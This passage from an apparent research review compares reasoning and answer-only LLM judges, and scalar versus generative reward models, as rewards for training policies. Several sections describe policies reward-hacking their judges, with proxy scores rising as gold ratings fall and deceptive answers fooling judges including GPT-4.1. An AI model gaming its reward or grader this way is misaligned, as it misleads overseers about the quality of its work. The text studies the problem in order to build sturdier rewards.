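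Longer reasoning helped too, though the judges that reasoned less were also less accurate. These judges were distilled from shorter traces that the gold judge produced at lower reasoning effort.

The rubric experiment tested whether a non-reasoning judge would do as well if it had the gold judge's criteria in writing. The gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used these rubrics both in training and when scoring the policy. This judge had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies still hacked it. Mahmoud and colleagues had found that a stronger verifier reduces the exploitation of rubrics, so the problem here may be how the judge applied the criteria.

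### The opposite ranking in creative writing

Raychev and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in October 2026. Their reasoning ("Thinking") judges were more accurate on fixed data than their Answer-Only judges, but policies trained against the Answer-Only judges were usually better.

The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that judges without reasoning, trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories labelled by readers' votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The policies wrote two stories for each prompt, and a judge compared them in both orders to choose the better one. The gold model then compared stories from different stages of training, and the team converted its verdicts into Elo ratings.

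The table gives the difference between the highest gold ratings reached with each kind of judge. Positive numbers favour Answer-Only.

| Policy size | Judge size | Difference in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +145 | 104 to 239 |
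| 4 billion | 4 billion | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-Only judges did better in seven of the eight settings, by clear margins in five. The average difference was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons, and repeating the training could change the results by more.

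Policies trained with Thinking judges also declined more after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others. In one run where the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. With a Thinking judge of that size, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. Larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, although Gao's team had looked for this pattern and not seen it.

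More training made a Thinking judge more accurate, but the policies trained against it did not get better. Researchers saved the judge at several points during its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the later version with 82.3%.

Making the judge larger than the policy still helped. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the 14-billion-parameter Answer-Only judge gave the best result of the five sizes. Among Thinking judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

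However, a higher gold rating may not mean better stories. At the peak of one Answer-Only run, 94% of the stories had the same opening line. The team also had a second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compare the best stories from the two kinds of training. It preferred the Answer-Only policy in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with an interval from 42% to 63%). That total combines 17 of 40 in the setting with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 in the setting with 14-billion-parameter judges. These results neither confirm nor refute the gold model's ranking.

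### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. The explanations below are inferences from comparing the designs, and neither team tested them.

First, the reasoning judges were trained differently. Raychev's Thinking judges were trained with GRPO on their verdicts and had no reasoning to copy, since the gold model wrote none. Liu's judges trained with GRPO alone also failed. In both studies, then, a reasoning judge trained only on its verdicts could score well on fixed answers and still work poorly as the reward for training a policy. Only Liu's distilled judges did better, and Raychev's main comparison had no equivalent. Raychev's team did try distilling from a general-purpose Qwen3 model, but the resulting judge was much less accurate, and they left it out of the main comparison.

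Second, the kind of judge that did best in each study worked the same way as the gold judge. Liu's gold judge reasoned, and so did the judges that led to high gold scores. Raychev's gold judge gave only a verdict, and the Answer-Only judges usually won. In both experiments, a judge does better if it shares the gold judge's preferences, including mistaken ones, on the strange answers that a policy writes late in training. Judges that work the same way may share more of those mistakes.

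Liu's results fit this explanation. A judge that has learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning has probably also learned its tendency to accept invented rules. A policy that exploits this weakness raises its score with both judges. A non-reasoning judge may have different weaknesses, and answers that exploit them get low scores from the gold judge. On this account, part of the reasoning judges' apparent advantage comes from sharing the gold judge's weaknesses.

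This explanation can't be complete. The deceptive answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which supplied no training data, so the weakness isn't confined to the gold judge and the judges trained on its data. Liu's judges trained by GRPO alone reasoned like the gold judge but still failed, so similar reasoning isn't enough.

Raychev and colleagues suggest a related explanation for their results. On unfamiliar stories, fine-tuned judges may revert to the preferences of the models they started from, and the Answer-Only judges may share more of these preferences with the Answer-Only gold model. They propose testing whether the gold model agrees with its untrained parent more on stories from late in training than on stories from early in training.

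Training length may matter as well. Liu's policies began their rapid rise after 700 to 1,000 steps, whereas Raychev's main runs lasted about 460. The steps aren't equivalent, but Raychev's training may have ended before the policies found a comparable trick. The studies also used different tasks and training algorithms.

A better experiment would train both kinds of judge on labels from a reasoning gold model, repeat this with a verdict-only gold model, and have people rate the final policies. If the kind of judge that produced better policies changed with the gold model, much of the difference in these studies would come from the choice of gold model.

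Neither study tested a standard scalar reward model, which has a scalar head trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Liu's non-reasoning judge writes a score as text, and Raychev's reads two answers and names the better one. The results therefore don't show whether a standard model would fail as Liu's judge did or do well as Raychev's did.

### Scalar and generative rewards from the same data

*RRC*, from August 2026, trained scalar and generative reward models from the same Llama models on the same 40,500 human comparisons. The generative models also learned from the written explanations that came with the comparisons. The generative model was much more accurate than the scalar model at picking the better of two answers on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but most of that advantage disappeared when each reward model was used to train a policy.

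The problem seems to come from how verdicts are converted into scores. In the usual method, the judge compares each new answer with a reference answer, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the verdict that the new answer is better. By the time the judge gives its verdict, its written reasoning has usually settled it, so this probability is close to 0 or 1. If six of eight answers beat the reference, all six get a reward near 1, and the policy can't learn that one of them is far better than the rest.

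The proposed remedy uses the judge only to compare answers, and counts wins. In the first version, the judge compares the policy's answers to a prompt with one another, and each answer earns 0.1 for every other answer it beats. An answer that beats five of the seven others gets 0.5. In the second version, the judge compares the policy's answers with a fixed set of "anchor" answers written by a reference policy.

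The judge can also vote eight times on each comparison. If the results of the first version form a cycle, an algorithm prioritises the comparisons with the largest majorities and drops weaker ones that conflict with them, leaving a consistent ranking.

The table gives results for a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with 8-billion-parameter reward models to reason before answering. The first three benchmarks test open-ended chat, and MATH-500 has known answers.

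| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Generative model, verdict probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Generative model, wins against other answers | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Generative model, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
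| Generative model, anchors and eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

With verdict probabilities, the generative model was slightly better than the scalar one on two benchmarks and slightly worse on the other two. Removing the reasoning to get more graded probabilities made little difference. Counting wins improved all four results. The same pattern appeared in most tests with 3-billion-parameter reward models and with a policy built from Qwen2.5.

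In the first version, win counts probably don't reflect how much better one answer is than another, though the researchers argue that they do. If eight answers have a consistent ranking, their wins are always 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0, whether the gaps in quality are large or tiny. Anchors can preserve some information about the size of these gaps, because two answers of similar quality will usually beat the same anchors. This may partly explain the anchors' small advantage, which the researchers attribute to having a fixed standard of comparison.

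Anchors don't always save computation either. Comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons, while comparing the eight answers with each other takes only 28. Using eight anchors takes fewer comparisons than a full tournament only when the policy writes more than 17 answers per prompt.

The experiment doesn't show that the scalar model's format held it back, because the model had no access to the written explanations and the researchers used its raw scores without trying to rank them. Viswanathan's team found that replacing a scalar model's scores with coarse ranks sometimes improves training, so ranking might give scalar models part of the gain in *RRC*.

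Language models graded the three chat benchmarks, and such grades can be very misleading, as with the Llama policy in Liu's study. The improvement on MATH-500, from 42.0 with the scalar model to 47.8 with anchors, is harder to explain as the policy deceiving the grader, because the problems have known answers.
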